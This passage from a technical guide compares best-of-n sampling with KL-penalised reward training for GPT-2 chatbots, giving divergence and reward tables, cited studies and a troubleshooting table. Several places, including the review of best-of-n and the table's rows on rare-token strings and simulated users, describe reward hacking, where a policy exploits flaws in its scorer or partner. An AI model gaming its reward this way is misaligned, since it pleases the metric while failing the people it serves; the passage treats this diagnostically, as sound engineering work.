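| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 nats | 99.6% |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the formula uses natural logarithms.)

### What training gains at equal divergence

In theory, reward training gains very little. For a given divergence, the ideal KL-penalised policy has the highest average reward that any policy can reach. In the weekend example, it barely improves on best-of-n:

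| Divergence from the reference model | Average reward, best of n | Average reward, ideal trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (4 samples) | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 1.62 (16 samples) | 1.81 | 1.82 |

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* shows that, when policies are judged by win rate instead of average reward, best-of-n is essentially the best of all policies that diverge equally from the base model.

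Actual training does worse than the ideal. In a summary post, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao's team reports that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n had the better trade-off between win rate and divergence. Gao's team also warns that KL divergence is unreliable for comparing methods. One possible reason is that a trained policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as starting more replies with "Well".

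Divergence in published GPT-2 runs was far from equal. The DailyDialog target is 0.5 per token, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the divergence this allows over a 20-token reply. To match best-of-16, the target would have to be about 0.09 per token.

Results at unequal divergence are mixed. In Kirk's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-16 did better than reward training on summaries but worse on instructions. With OPT, best-of-n improved on the supervised model only above 350 million parameters, probably because the smaller reward models were too inaccurate to rank the samples well. Best-of-n still kept the variety between outputs for different posts. In the smallest model, its diversity scores were 0.85 for distinct sequences and 0.72 for meaning, almost the same as the supervised model's.

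Best-of-n sampling, which picks the reply with the highest reward score, can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed, according to a statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The damage is limited because choosing from 16 samples makes no reply more than 16 times as probable as it would be in a single sample.

Training has practical advantages that the comparison at equal divergence doesn't measure. The trained model writes one reply instead of 16 and doesn't need a scorer while users wait. This makes only a modest difference in compute for the smallest GPT-2, but best-of-n could require much more compute with a large reward model. Training can also make a good reply common even if the supervised model writes it only once in 10,000 attempts, as long as the run samples it often enough to learn from it.

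Training also has the advantage of using rewards that can't be calculated live. METEOR and intent match both compare a reply with the recorded human one, which is available during training but not in a conversation with a new user. Best-of-n would need a different scorer, such as a network trained to predict those scores.

Training with automatically checked rewards can lower the quality of best-of-*n* sampling when *n* is large, because the trained policy produces a narrower range of replies to choose from. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses this by training the policy for the highest score among *k* samples instead of the average score, which rewards it for keeping different kinds of reply.

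When a GPT-2 chatbot has a scorer that works in live use, best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model is the baseline for judging reward training. If the reward-trained model can't match it in blind comparisons, its only advantage is that it needs less compute per reply.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Measure that shows it | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while people's ratings fall | Held-back scorer and blind comparisons at several points in the run | Reward hacking | Go back to the best earlier version, then repair the reward and retrain |
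| The same reply to every message | Similarity between replies to different messages | The reward overrates a stock phrase | Penalise the phrase or retrain the reward model, then restart |
| Almost the same reply each time to one message | Entropy, and similarity among 16 samples | Small score differences with a weak KL penalty, or too few samples in training | Test other KL settings, mix in good replies from the supervised model, or use best-of-n |
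| New wording but always the same content | Distinct n-grams steady or rising while variety of meaning falls | Narrow supervised data | Add conversations from more varied sources |
| Long, confident replies that help no more than before | Reply length, and blind comparisons between replies of similar length | The scorer favours length | Subtract a penalty for length |
| Fluent replies that don't fit the conversation | Separate ratings for fluency and suitability | No supervised stage, or a reward that ignores context | Start from the supervised model and score the reply together with its history |
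| Strings of rare or repeated tokens | Reading samples, and KL divergence from the reference model | The policy has found errors in the reward model | Strengthen the KL penalty and add such strings to the reward model's bad examples |
| Good single replies but tiresome conversations | Live conversations, and repetition between turns | The reward covers one turn at a time | Reward whole conversations and include earlier turns in the score |
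| Success with the simulated user but not with people | Tests with people and with an unfamiliar simulator | The policy exploits its partner's habits | Train with several partners |
| No change after many updates | Spread of rewards among ten replies to the same message | All the replies score about the same | Add a short supervised stage or a finer reward |
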